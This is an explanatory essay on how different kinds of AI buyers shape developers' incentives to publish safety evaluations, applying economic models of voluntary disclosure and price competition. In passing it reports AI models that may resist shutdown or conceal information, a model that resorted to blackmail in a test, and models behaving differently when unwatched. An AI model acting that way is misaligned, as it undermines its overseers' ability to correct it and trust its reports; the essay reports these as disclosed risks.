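# How customer demand for AI systems shapes developers' willingness to publish safety evaluations

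## What developers publish about safety, and who buys AI systems

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, then decide how much of what they found to publish and in what detail. The law now requires them to publish some of this, but much of it is still their choice. They sell these systems to individual subscribers, large firms, programmers and governments. These customers may or may not influence what developers publish about safety. Economists who study disclosure have asked the same question about restaurant kitchens and food labels. The answer may depend on whether customers want a low price, a system that does their own work well, or a name that impresses other people.

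### Safety evaluations and capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests how well an AI system performs tasks, such as fixing code or solving math problems. A safety evaluation tests whether the system can cause harm or help someone cause it, or whether it behaves in ways its developers and users do not want. Developers usually report both in a system card, often called a model card, which describes a model's abilities, risks and test results.

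Dangerous-capability evaluations measure both how much harm a model could do and how skilled it is. For example, to find out whether a model could help a criminal break into a company's network, testers give it software that has a flaw and record whether it finds the flaw and writes a program that exploits it. A high score is a warning, but it also shows considerable programming skill, so a security team that wants to find the flaws in its own software before an intruder does will see it as a reason to use the model.

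In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview and, citing a leap in its hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic paired the warning with summaries of the model's scores on capability tests, but gave the details of unrepaired flaws only to the people who could repair them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a competitor with an obvious interest in the charge, later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". The warning had some substance, because the unrepaired flaws were real. Altman could still be right, since true evidence of danger can also sell a product.

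Other safety evaluations have no such benefit for the seller. In the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors that its models may resist shutdown or conceal information, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile by an investment-research firm. Customers want neither behavior, so a developer that publishes evidence of them is only telling buyers about a defect. Its willingness to publish a frightening hacking score is therefore poor evidence that it would publish an embarrassing result.

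### What a developer decides

A developer makes several decisions before publishing a safety result, and it can stop at any of them. It may never run the test, which is hard for outsiders to detect. If a system card doesn't mention biological weapons, for example, a reader cannot tell from the card whether the developer skipped the test or withheld a result it didn't like.

Even if a developer runs a safety test, it may keep the result to itself. Voluntary disclosure means publishing true, checkable information that no law requires. Selective disclosure means publishing favourable results and leaving out unfavourable ones. AI suppliers can do this by highlighting the benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) on which they do well and under-reporting limitations and safety risks, as *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) points out. Readers can rarely tell whether this has happened. According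 to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published material usually omits the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusions generalise, and whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings.

The timing of publication also matters. If a result is published before release, critics can object while the developer can still hold the model back. A result published at release arrives with the marketing, and one published afterward reaches customers who may already have built products on the model. Results also go out of date as developers keep adjusting their systems, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound assessment can become misleading within days or weeks.

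*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download AI models. Of these models, 498 had a card, and 376 had fields devoted to safety. But many of the safety passages were general disclaimers that the model may produce harmful content, and didn't describe how it had been tested or where it had failed. The number of models with cards is therefore a poor measure of how much buyers can learn from them.

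In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 13 large commercial developers and found that they tended to publish evaluations of both capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail about their methods for outsiders to repeat the evaluations. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

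The last decision is whether to allow third-party assurance, which means testing or auditing of a developer's claims by an outside body. Only some of the companies in Wan and colleagues' sample allowed it before release. Developers who give outsiders access to non-public information mostly do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and they have substantial influence over the timing and scope of the work and the publication of its findings. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At level one the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at level four the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible.

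Publishing more is not always better, though. Developers should not publicize a software flaw before it is fixed, for example, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. This is partly why they want auditors, who can examine information that should not be public.

### Who buys

Individuals are by far the largest group of users. Sacra reports that more than a billion people a week were using OpenAI's ChatGPT by August 2026. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 30% of US internet users will use ChatGPT weekly in 2026, while 21.8% will use Google's Gemini and 5.4% will use Anthropic's Claude. Many individuals pay nothing, because ChatGPT has a free version. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, which ranges from $20 to $200 for Claude.

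Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a conference on 4 November 2026 that most of the company's revenue now comes from sales to businesses. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed the remark from Reuters in *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (2026). *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic $17 billion. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

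Demand for Anthropic's systems is concentrated among large customers. In the year to September 2026, a little over 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each. Together they brought in $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, by Sacra's reading of the prospectus, and some 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. The average large customer spent about $2.2 million and the average small one about $230. Roughly 250 customers spent more than $10 million each (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), and the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Buyers of this size can ask to see a specific safety test, whereas a subscriber paying $20 a month can only read what the developer has published.

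Software developers buy access to a model and build their own products on it. They pay by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to Sacra, Anthropic charges $2 for a million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $10 for a million output tokens (the text the model writes). The larger Opus 5.5 costs twice as much. Payment by use made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and individual and business subscriptions made up the other 21%. Not all of that 79% came from software developers, because large firms on enterprise plans also pay by use, and the two groups overlap. Unlike other buyers, software developers often sell what they build to customers who may not know which model it uses.

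The size of government demand is harder to judge. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* puts the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts at $90.7 billion across 1,319 contracts, or 98.9% of the federal total. Potential value is the most a contract allows, and actual spending may fall well short of it. The rest of the federal government accounts for about $1 billion on the same measure. FedScoop, a government technology news outlet, reported federal deals for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude at prices as low as $0.47 to $1 per agency. Under a newer agreement, announced by the General Services Administration in September 2026, agencies pay for ChatGPT by the token at a 50% discount with no minimum order.

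### Why they buy

Price-driven demand comes from buyers who mainly choose the cheapest system that is good enough. An online shop that needs product descriptions in Spanish might try several models, find them all acceptable and pick the cheapest. Quality-driven demand comes from buyers who pay more for a system that works better for their own use, including more safely. A clinic, for example, might pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes when it summarises patients' medication. Status-driven demand comes from buyers who pay partly to impress others. A consultancy might license the most talked-about model partly so that it can mention it when pitching to clients.

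A single buyer can care about price, reliability and status at once. A law firm may sort its email with the cheapest model, pay more for one that reads contracts reliably, and put a famous supplier's name on its website. Status can also come from things other than a model's capabilities. A bank, for example, might want its customers to notice that it chose a developer known for caution.

Sellers appeal to several motives at once. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's own account, in its prospectus, of why businesses choose Claude. Anthropic told investors that it builds Claude to follow written rules about safety and honesty, and that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with the previous version. The seller's account cannot show which reason led to any given sale. Revenue figures can't either, because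 they record who paid but not why.

### Harm to the buyer and harm to others

Even a buyer who cares a great deal about quality may care about only some safety results. A firm suffers if an AI system it bought invents a figure in its tax return or deletes its customer records, so it has reason to pay for a safer system and to want evidence that the system is safer. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic told investors the law is unclear about when the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, bind the organisation using it, which gives such firms some cause for concern.

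Other harms fall on people who didn't buy the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images made of a person without their consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that isn't reflected in the price of the system that produced the image. Economists call this a market failure, and it is worse when the harm is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace to its source. A buyer may ignore such harm, in which case a test that measures it has no commercial value to that buyer.

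Some buyers may even want the capabilities that the test identifies as dangerous. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or its commercial terms contributed 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which comes to roughly $2 billion. A developer that enforces its rules gives up paying customers like these. Only an unknown part of this revenue came from harmful use, since a customer can break commercial terms without hurting anybody.

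Harm to others can become harm to the buyer. If a court makes a firm pay for damage that its AI agent did to a stranger, the firm has a reason to read the safety tests it used to skip. The buyer and the user can also be different people. When a hospital buys a system, for example, the patient suffers from its mistakes.

### Four views of what buyers do to disclosure

One view is that buyers reward publication because they treat silence as a bad sign, so a developer with good safety results gains by publishing them and its competitors have to follow. A second is that price competition discourages publication, because testing and reporting cost money that developers can't recover from buyers who want the cheapest adequate system. A third is that status-driven buying favours impressive results, including alarming ones, and gives developers little reason to publish dull or embarrassing ones.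 A fourth is that rivals, liability and law matter more than buyers of any sort.

No published study appears to test directly whether status-driven and price-driven demand have different effects on what AI developers disclose about safety. The closest papers address related questions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models how competition among firms that build on AI affects spending on safety, which is a separate decision from publishing results. *When Life Gives You AI* reports an experiment that compares partial with full disclosure in a market for AI systems. Because the experimenters set the disclosure rules, the results are evidence about how people respond to information, not about what would lead a developer to release it. A direct test would need to compare what developers with equally good or bad safety results publish when they face each kind of buyer.

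## The view that buyers reward developers who publish

The argument that buyers will lead developers to publish safety results depends on buyers assuming the worst of a developer that publishes nothing. Even a developer with mediocre results would then have a reason to publish them.

### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose five developers sell AI systems that are alike except in safety. On a safety test marked from 0 to 100, they score 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Each developer knows its own score, but buyers know only the five scores, not which developer got which. They will pay $1 for each point of safety they expect to get.

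If nobody publishes, buyers can't tell the systems apart, so they pay the average of $50 for each. The developers that scored 75 and 100 can earn more by publishing, so they do. Buyers now know that the silent developers scored 0, 25 or 50, and pay them only $25. The developer that scored 50 had nothing to gain from publishing before, but now it gains $25, so it publishes too. The average of the two remaining scores is 12.5, so the developer that scored 25 gains $12.50 by publishing. Only the developer that scored 0 stays silent, and buyers can work out its score from that.

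Economists call this process unraveling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the classic versions of the argument in 1981, and Daughety and Reinganum (2007) restate it in *Communicating Quality*. Buyers pay every silent seller according to the average quality of the silent group, so the best seller in that group always gains by disclosing its quality. This continues until every seller's quality is known. The steps need not happen one after another, because a developer that can follow the reasoning will publish at the start.

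This works even if developers aren't public-spirited and no law compels them to publish. Buyers don't have to care much about safety either. If they paid one cent per point instead of $1, the developer that scored 25 would still gain by publishing, though only 12.5 cents instead of $12.50.

But the argument depends on four conditions. Buyers must be able to check a published result, or the developer that scored 0 could claim a score of 100. They must also know that the developer has a result to publish, and they must treat silence with suspicion. Finally, publishing must cost the developer nothing.

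### When publishing costs something

Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) modelled what happens when disclosure has a cost. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) generalise these models and explain that the cost may be the expense of proving a claim or the seller's losses when regulators, customers or competitors learn of it.

Suppose now that there are many developers, with scores running evenly from 0 to 100, and that publishing costs $10. Call *t* the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and silence. If it publishes, it receives *t* dollars and pays 10. If it stays silent, buyers group it with everyone who scored below *t*, and the average of that group is *t*/2. So:

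*t* − 10 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 20.

Developers that scored above 20 publish. Those below 20 don't, and buyers pay them $10 each. A developer that scored 19 deserves more than $10, but it would keep only $9 if it published.

When publishing has a cost, the cut-off for publishing depends on how much buyers care about safety. If they pay 50 cents per point instead of $1, the equation becomes 0.5*t* − 10 = 0.25*t*, and the cut-off rises from 20 to 40. At 20 cents per point it reaches 100, and almost nobody publishes. Price-driven buyers pay little for safety beyond what is good enough, so on this reasoning developers who sell to them should publish less than developers who sell to quality-driven buyers. Status-driven buyers will reward a good safety score only if it impresses the people they want to impress.

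But a cost doesn't always stop unraveling. Bertomeu and colleagues show that every seller may still disclose if extremely bad outcomes are common enough. The silent group could then include sellers so bad that its average is very low, and a merely poor seller will pay to avoid being judged by that average. A buyer who fears that an untested AI agent might delete the company's records would put this kind of pressure to disclose on developers with unimpressive results.

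Bertomeu and colleagues also consider sellers whose disclosure costs differ and are known only to themselves. Buyers then can't tell whether a seller is silent because its result is bad or because its disclosure costs are unusually high, so they judge silence less harshly. The model can also explain why some sellers publish bad news: their disclosure costs are low, and silence would make buyers suspect something worse. When the economists fitted the model to company managers' earnings forecasts, many of which contained bad news, they estimated that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely. An AI developer that publishes an embarrassing safety result may therefore be acting out of self-interest, although earnings forecasts are much easier to check afterwards than most safety claims.

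Buyers may also learn about quality from the price. Daughety and Reinganum model a firm whose better products cost more to make, so a high price can be evidence of high quality. But a high price also loses sales, and firms with better products must raise their prices more to convince buyers. When disclosure costs are moderate, firms with the best products therefore pay to disclose, while the rest rely on price to signal quality. A safeguard that checks every request to an AI system could support such a signal because it adds to the cost of each sale, but testing before release could not, because its cost doesn't depend on the number of customers.

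### When there may be no result to publish

Unraveling can also fail when disclosure is free, if buyers aren't sure that the seller has anything to disclose. Ronald Dye in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon in 1988, studied sellers who may have no information and cannot prove it when they have none. A seller with bad news can then pretend to have no information.

Suppose one of nine developers has never run the safety test. Buyers expect its system to be average, worth $50. The other eight developers' scores run evenly from 0 to 100, so two score below 25, averaging 12.5. If those two don't publish, the average value of the three systems without published scores is (50 + 12.5 + 12.5)/3, or $25. A developer that scored 25 therefore gains nothing by publishing, and one that scored less would lose money. If four of the nine had never run the test, the cut-off for publishing would rise to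 40.

In this example the untested developer happens to have no result, but a real developer can choose not to run a test. Suppose buyers will pay $50 for a system they know is untested. A developer that expects an average score has no reason to test, because testing and publishing would also bring in $50 on average, minus the cost of the test. A developer that suspects it would score badly has a reason not to test. A developer that can test in secret does best, because it can publish a good score and, if the score is bad, claim it never ran the test.

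Buyers could respond by penalizing developers as harshly for not running a test as for not publishing its result, and developers would then have to test as well as publish. This is reasonable for a cheap, standard test that any competent developer would have run. But if a test needs virologists and months of laboratory work, a developer with a safe system might skip it too, so buyers can infer much less from its absence.

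### Developers who say that safety sells

Anthropic's leaders are the best-known advocates of the view that the market rewards safety. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told an audience at Stanford's business school that businesses do not want a model that makes things up or produces harmful output. "It's actually really good for business to be safe," she said in an interview that McDowell (2026) published. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability" (Kahn, 2025, *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*). The company also uses safety to sell its models, promoting its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in an information sheet for business customers. At a conference in Washington, Dario Amodei said that the company's focus on safe and secure models didn't conflict with having the best one, the trade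 publication CIO Dive reported.

The company goes further and says that this demand can change how its rivals behave. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists a "race to the top on safety" among the company's values, meaning that developers should have to compete to build the safest and most secure systems. It adds that "the market agrees" that such systems are important. Dario Amodei made a similar case in Time's *Inside Anthropic*. Anthropic has also given its competitors some help by sharing expensive material from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to its *Red teaming and model evaluations*, other people downloaded one of these datasets hundreds of thousands of times. Anthropic published this material voluntarily, though sharing material that helps others test is easier than publishing a bad result about one's own product.

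Most of these statements are about selling safe systems, and they don't show that publishing safety results helps to sell a system. A customer that tries a model on its own work for a month will find out how often it makes things up, even without reading the system card. Kahn reports that finance and health-care customers pushed the software company Salesforce towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt that its model was more secure. He adds that independent safety benchmarks supported this impression, and buyers can use such benchmarks even if the developer publishes nothing. Developers' own publications matter most for problems that neither a customer's trial nor an outside benchmark is likely to uncover, such as a rare failure or a tendency to deceive.

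Daniela Amodei also qualified her claim, saying that safety and revenue were completely aligned "until pretty recently" but are now in tension because capabilities are advancing faster than Anthropic can understand the risks. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, customers wanted access, which created pressure to release it earlier, and she found it uncomfortable to refuse them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that her brother has also admitted that the company struggles to balance safety with profits. These admissions deserve more weight than the slogans, since a company that markets itself on safety has an interest in claiming that safety attracts customers.

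Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Catastrophic Liability*, that thorough safety documentation gives a developer a competitive advantage, drawing on nuclear power, aviation, health care and cybersecurity. The advantage they describe comes mainly from lower legal risk and greater regulatory certainty, and hardly at all from customers who prefer the better-documented product. They concede that some firms may gain from secrecy in the short term.

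If the unraveling argument is right that buyers punish silence, competitors should have followed quickly once one leading developer published. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Meta took 17 months to publish a safety framework after Anthropic had published the first. This is a fair objection to the idea of a fast race, but it is weaker evidence about unraveling, because a safety framework contains promises rather than test results. Meta was also giving its main models away, so it had few paying customers to lose. The essay accepts that competition can produce some improvements, because customers complain about unreliable models and a developer that fixes a problem puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. But it argues that this pressure won't reach every developer. Anthropic itself seems not to rely on customers alone, since Kahn notes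 that it endorsed a California law requiring developers of powerful models to disclose what they are doing to prevent catastrophes.

### What buyers and developers can know

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, accept the market argument in principle but doubt that it works well enough for AI. If companies and customers both have accurate information about a product's safety, customers will avoid an unsafe product or pay less for it, and its maker's reputation will suffer. But customers can't judge the safety of aviation software by inspecting it, and they will find a complex neural network just as hard to judge. If they can't tell how risky a system is, they can't adjust what they will pay for it.

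A defender of unraveling can reply that the argument already assumes buyers are ignorant, and concludes that sellers will supply the missing information. An objector therefore has to show that the developer can't inform buyers convincingly or lacks the information itself.

Askell and colleagues give reasons to believe that developers often don't know how safe their systems are. A neural network can receive far too many inputs for anyone to test them all, and even experts struggle to explain its decisions or predict its failures. A developer may therefore believe that its system is safe and be wrong. In the worked examples every developer knew its exact score, but a real developer has a rough estimate, and two competent teams might disagree about it. Publishing the estimate still helps buyers, but it may not distinguish a good system from a mediocre one clearly enough for the developer to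 charge more.

Askell and colleagues argue against customers waiting to see which systems cause harm after release, because some failures may be irreversible or catastrophic. They say such failures become more likely as people rely on more capable systems for more important work. Waiting is a sensible way to catch invoice errors, but it is too dangerous when a chatbot might help someone make a biological weapon.

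Even well-informed buyers may ignore harm to others. Askell and colleagues mention biased software for deciding whom to detain before trial, which is more likely to harm the accused than the court that bought it. In the worked example, such a buyer pays little or nothing per point, so any cost of publishing may deter the developer from doing it.

They also worry that if the first company to develop a system gains a large advantage, a company can move ahead by spending less time on safety, which gives its rivals a reason to cut back too. They think other industries avoid this largely because regulation, liability and market forces make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They acknowledge that being first may not be such an advantage, since companies that enter a market later often do better. Their argument is about investment in safety rather than publication, but a developer that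 skips tests to save time will also have less to publish.

They wrote before chatbots had a mass market and before long system cards became routine. Buyers now have far more to read, but safety is still hard to measure, which affects whether they can check what they read.

### How well the conditions fit AI

Buyers can check some safety claims themselves. An insurer can test a model on a thousand old claims and count its mistakes, but it can't easily check whether the model would help a terrorist or behave differently when nothing suggests it is being watched. For such questions it relies largely on the developer's word. When Anthropic (2026) revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, it said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation, welcomes the company's new Risk Reports but notes that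 they still rely largely on self-reporting. In April Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose its board, the power to request external reviews of these reports. Such reviews could make the reports more credible if the trust requests them and the reviewers get enough access.

However, outside certification may not inform buyers. Daughety and Reinganum summarise a 1999 model by Alessandro Lizzeri in which a single certifier sets its own fee and decides what to reveal. It reveals nothing about the sellers it certifies, yet all sellers pay, because buyers would assume that any seller who refused had the worst quality. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each point were worth $1 to buyers, the certifier could charge $50, the full difference in value between an average system and the worst one. When many certifiers compete, they reveal everything and charge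 only enough to cover their costs. So if developers are to have their claims certified, the number of organisations able to certify them matters.

Buyers are more likely to know that a result exists when a developer has said in advance what it will test. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a framework that sets out how the company evaluates its models for several kinds of catastrophic risk. The company uses this framework to comply with a California law, SB 53. A reader could compare the framework with a system card and ask about anything missing. If no developer has promised to test for a danger, this comparison doesn't help, and a developer can still avoid bad results by not running the test.

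It is plausible that customers that spend millions of dollars and employ people to vet suppliers would be suspicious of a developer that doesn't publish safety results, though they may get the information privately, under contract. This is less plausible for people who pay $20 a month or nothing, many of whom may never notice that a result is missing.

The condition that publishing is free clearly fails. A large developer can easily afford the ordinary costs, such as staff time and legal advice, but bad publicity may do more damage. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues from the history of airlines that a company which names its own dangers can harm itself more than one which says nothing. It acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have worked on engineers, safety researchers, investors and business customers. If that is right, the same disclosure could attract business customers but frighten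 consumers. Anthropic told investors that safety incidents could damage its reputation and business, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. That worry gives a developer reason to find dangerous flaws early, but also to be careful about announcing them.

Anthropic has nevertheless published at least one unflattering result. In 2025 it disclosed that a model had resorted to blackmail in a test. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) discusses the disclosure. Kahn reports that by December the company was on course for annualised revenue of nearly $10 billion, more than ten times what it had generated in 2024. He attributes its success with businesses largely to better performance on their tasks, especially coding, so the growth does not show whether customers liked or disliked the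 disclosure.

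## The view that price competition discourages publication

A developer with a good safety result can lose money by publishing it, even if publishing is free and buyers believe the result. If the result persuades buyers that two systems are equally safe, they will switch between them more readily for a lower price. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, built a model in which this risk is enough to stop the seller of a high-quality product from disclosing its quality. The risk is a harder problem for the unraveling argument than the cost of publishing, because cheaper testing wouldn't remove it.

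### How good news can start a price war

Harold Hotelling's 1929 model helps show the mechanism. Two sellers stand at opposite ends of a line, and buyers stand at even intervals between them. A buyer's position represents taste. For example, a programmer whose tools already work with one developer's AI model stands near that developer. Buying from a more distant seller is less convenient, and *t* is the dollar value a buyer at one end loses by buying from the other. A large *t* means buyers see the two products as very different. Production costs nothing, and the buyers together count as one unit, so a seller that charges $10 and wins half of them earns $5.

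If *t* is 10 and the two systems seem equally safe, both sellers charge $10 and earn $5. Neither can earn more by changing only its own price. A seller would win 55% of buyers at $9 and keep 45% at $11, earning $4.95 either way. For any value of *t*, each seller charges *t* and earns *t*/2.

Now both developers publish safety results showing that their models are equally safe. Some buyers had stayed with one developer only because they weren't sure about the other, so *t* falls from 10 to 6. If both still charged $10, a seller that cut its price to $9 would win 58% of buyers and earn $5.25. Both therefore cut their prices to $6, where each earns $3. At a price of $10, publication has raised the price elasticity of demand (the percentage fall in the quantity bought when a seller raises its price by 1%) from 1 to about 1.7.

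Letting *t* fall is a simplification. Hotz and Xiao instead keep buyers' tastes fixed and get a similar effect by assuming two kinds of buyer. "Quality-satisficers" want a product that is good enough and pay nothing for further improvement, much like price-driven buyers, while "quality-lovers" pay for every improvement. Most satisficers are located near seller A and most quality-lovers near seller B. In an AI market, A's tools might suit online shops and B's hospitals.

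An example that fits their model shows why A may hide a good result. Let *t* be 10, let quality-lovers value high quality at $8 more than low quality, and let their share of customers rise steadily from zero beside A to 100% beside B. B has published a high score. If A publishes nothing and buyers assume its quality is average, quality-lovers see a $4 gap in B's favour. B then charges $13.17 and earns $6.93, while A charges $11.83 and earns $5.60. If A publishes an equally high score, the gap disappears and the sellers compete for all customers, instead of each relying on its own kind. Both then charge $10 and earn $5. But if quality-lovers were equally common everywhere along the line, A would earn only $4.36 by staying silent, so it would publish.

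In this example, A would stay silent whether its score were good or bad, so buyers can't infer anything from its silence and are right to treat A as average. Hotz and Xiao concede that the same market can turn out differently. If buyers assume that a silent seller has the worst quality, A must publish a good score to keep its customers. Whether silence lasts in the model therefore depends on what buyers expect.

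As indirect evidence, Hotz and Xiao point out that American used-car dealers, restaurants and hospitals have all opposed laws requiring disclosure. Their trade associations would seem to have little reason to spend money fighting such laws if nearly every seller would publish voluntarily. Their opposition fits the model, but they may have had other reasons for it. The restaurant association, for instance, complained that hygiene grades reduced complex issues to one inspector's subjective decision.

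### When the results show a real difference

Publication instead raises the safer seller's profit if it reveals a large enough gap in safety. If *t* stays at 10 and the results show that one model is safer by an amount worth $6 to every buyer, the safer seller charges $12, wins 60% of buyers and earns $7.20. Its competitor charges $8, keeps 40% and earns $3.20. The safer seller therefore publishes, because doing so raises its profit by $2.20.

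The results might reveal a safety gap between the two systems and also make buyers more willing to switch. If *g* is the value of the gap, the safer seller earns (3*t* + *g*)²/(18*t*). If *t* falls to 6 and the gap is worth $6, it earns $5.33, barely more than the $5 it earned when nobody published. At that *t*, a seller whose lead is worth less than about $5.24 earns more by not publishing. The incentive to publish therefore depends on whether publication makes the two systems look more different or more alike, and by how much.

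Even a developer that buyers wrongly distrust may not want to correct them. Suppose buyers believe its model is worth $6 less than a rival's, when it is actually just as safe. The developer earns $3.20 while they believe this. If it proves them wrong, it earns $5 if *t* stays at 10, but only $3 if *t* falls to 6.

Fierce price competition does not always discourage publication. If *t* is 6 from the start, revealing a $6 gap raises the safer seller's profit by $2.33, slightly more than when *t* is 10. Buyers who switch easily will also switch to a safer product if they value the safety. But if the gap is worth only 60 cents to price-driven buyers, the safer seller gains about 20 cents, and even a small publishing cost can outweigh that. If buyers ignore harm to strangers, publishing a test of that harm won't start a price war or bring in any money.

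Other theoretical work supports the idea that sellers fear looking alike. *Meet-the-competition clauses and the strategic disclosure of product quality* examines sellers who can promise to match a competitor's price. The promise makes them more willing to disclose, because they can keep prices high even if their products prove equally good. Carnehl, Sobolev and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Vertical Differentiation with Information*, consider a third party that publishes information about two competing products. If everyone buys one product or the other, the two firms' combined profit is highest when the third party reveals only which product is better. Buyers do best when it withholds any information that would overturn their prior ranking of the products, because they gain more from price competition than they lose by sometimes choosing the worse product. On this model, sellers may welcome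 a safety ranking that raises the prices their customers pay.

### Where the theories disagree

Economists disagree about whether competition alone can stop sellers from publishing or only makes them more sensitive to the cost of publishing. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) take the second position in *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, which compares two competing sellers with a cartel that controls both products. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each point is worth $1 to buyers, the model's parameter *t* is 100, and publishing costs $10. By their formulas, a competing seller publishes only if it scores above 61, while the cartel publishes the better of its two scores whenever that score is above 38. When a competing seller reveals a good score, its rival cuts its price to keep customers, which reduces the seller's gain. A cartel can instead raise the prices of both products.

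With these figures, competing sellers publish nothing once the cost passes about $18, while the cartel keeps publishing until the cost reaches about $28. At zero cost, both reveal everything. *Voluntary Quality Disclosure and Market Interaction* also finds that two competing firms reveal less than a monopolist.

Levin and colleagues add that more disclosure always benefits buyers in their model, but that sellers already publish more than is best for buyers and sellers combined once the cost of publishing is counted. If sellers can commit to a publication rule before they learn their results, they publish too little, both for buyers alone and for buyers and sellers combined. A developer that decides before testing what it will release is in a similar position, so committing in advance doesn't necessarily mean it will publish more.

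*Competition and Disclosure* (Board, 2009) finds that competition can prevent full disclosure even when disclosure is free. In the model, as Levin and colleagues summarise it, sellers know each other's quality and buyers differ in how much they will pay for quality. The better seller always publishes, and the weaker one publishes if its quality is neither too low nor too close to its rival's. For example, a developer that scored 88 against a rival's 90 might withhold its score and let buyers think its product is less safe than it is. It can then sell at a low price to buyers who care little about safety, which is more profitable than a price war between two nearly identical products. A law that forces it to publish can benefit buyers at the sellers' expense.

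*Strategic Disclosure and Signaling of Product Quality with Price Competition* (Janssen and Roy, 2011) reaches a more extreme result, in which every seller may stay silent even though publishing costs almost nothing. Buyers in the model can still infer quality from the price. Suppose a safe system is worth $90 to a buyer and costs $40 to supply, while a less safe one is worth $60 and costs $20. If neither of two sellers publishes, a safe seller charges $80. It doesn't undercut a safe rival because buyers would take a slightly lower price as a sign that its system is less safe. If both sellers had published proof of safety, they could undercut each other, and the price would fall to their $40 cost.

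Whether this silence can last depends on how common safe systems are. With these figures, it can last at any publishing cost if at least half of all systems are safe, but only at a cost of $6 or more if just a fifth are. It is also possible for all the safe sellers to publish if the cost is low enough. But when buyers will pay less for extra quality than it costs to supply, neither seller publishes, however little publishing costs. A monopolist has no rival to undercut it, so it would publish a good result if the publishing cost were low.

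AI buyers probably could not learn about safety from prices in this way. Larger models cost more, as Anthropic's prices show, so prices would mostly tell buyers about computing costs. If AI developers stay silent about safety to protect their prices, their customers probably remain ignorant of it, which makes silence more harmful than it is in Janssen and Roy's model.

Several other studies find that competition encourages disclosure. Levin and colleagues describe a 1995 model by Ronald Dye and Sri Sridhar in which traders aren't sure whether a firm has any information. They also describe Stivers's 2004 adaptation of it to product quality, in which more firms or fiercer competition leads to more disclosure. AI buyers face the same uncertainty about what a developer knows. Janssen and Teteryanikova, in *Horizontal Product Differentiation*, argue that competition also restores unraveling when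 products differ in taste but not in quality. This might help explain why a developer would readily publish which programming languages its model handles, but it has little bearing on safety, because most buyers would rank models' safety in the same order.

*Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2021) found in a laboratory experiment that competition between people who held information made them disclose significantly more of it, though not all of it. Recipients were no better at judging what had been withheld, so the improvement came from the extra disclosure. *A Note on Quality Disclosure and Competition* (Jansen, 2017) shows that product differences can increase or decrease disclosure, depending on how much disclosure costs. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether more competition between AI developers would lead them to publish more safety results or fewer.

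### Thin margins

A simpler argument is that price competition leaves developers too little money for testing. In the Hotelling example, a developer that earns $5 can pay $4 to test its model and report the results, but one that earns $3 can't. It also can't pass the cost on to customers, because the cost is the same however many customers it has and so doesn't change the price that brings in the most money.

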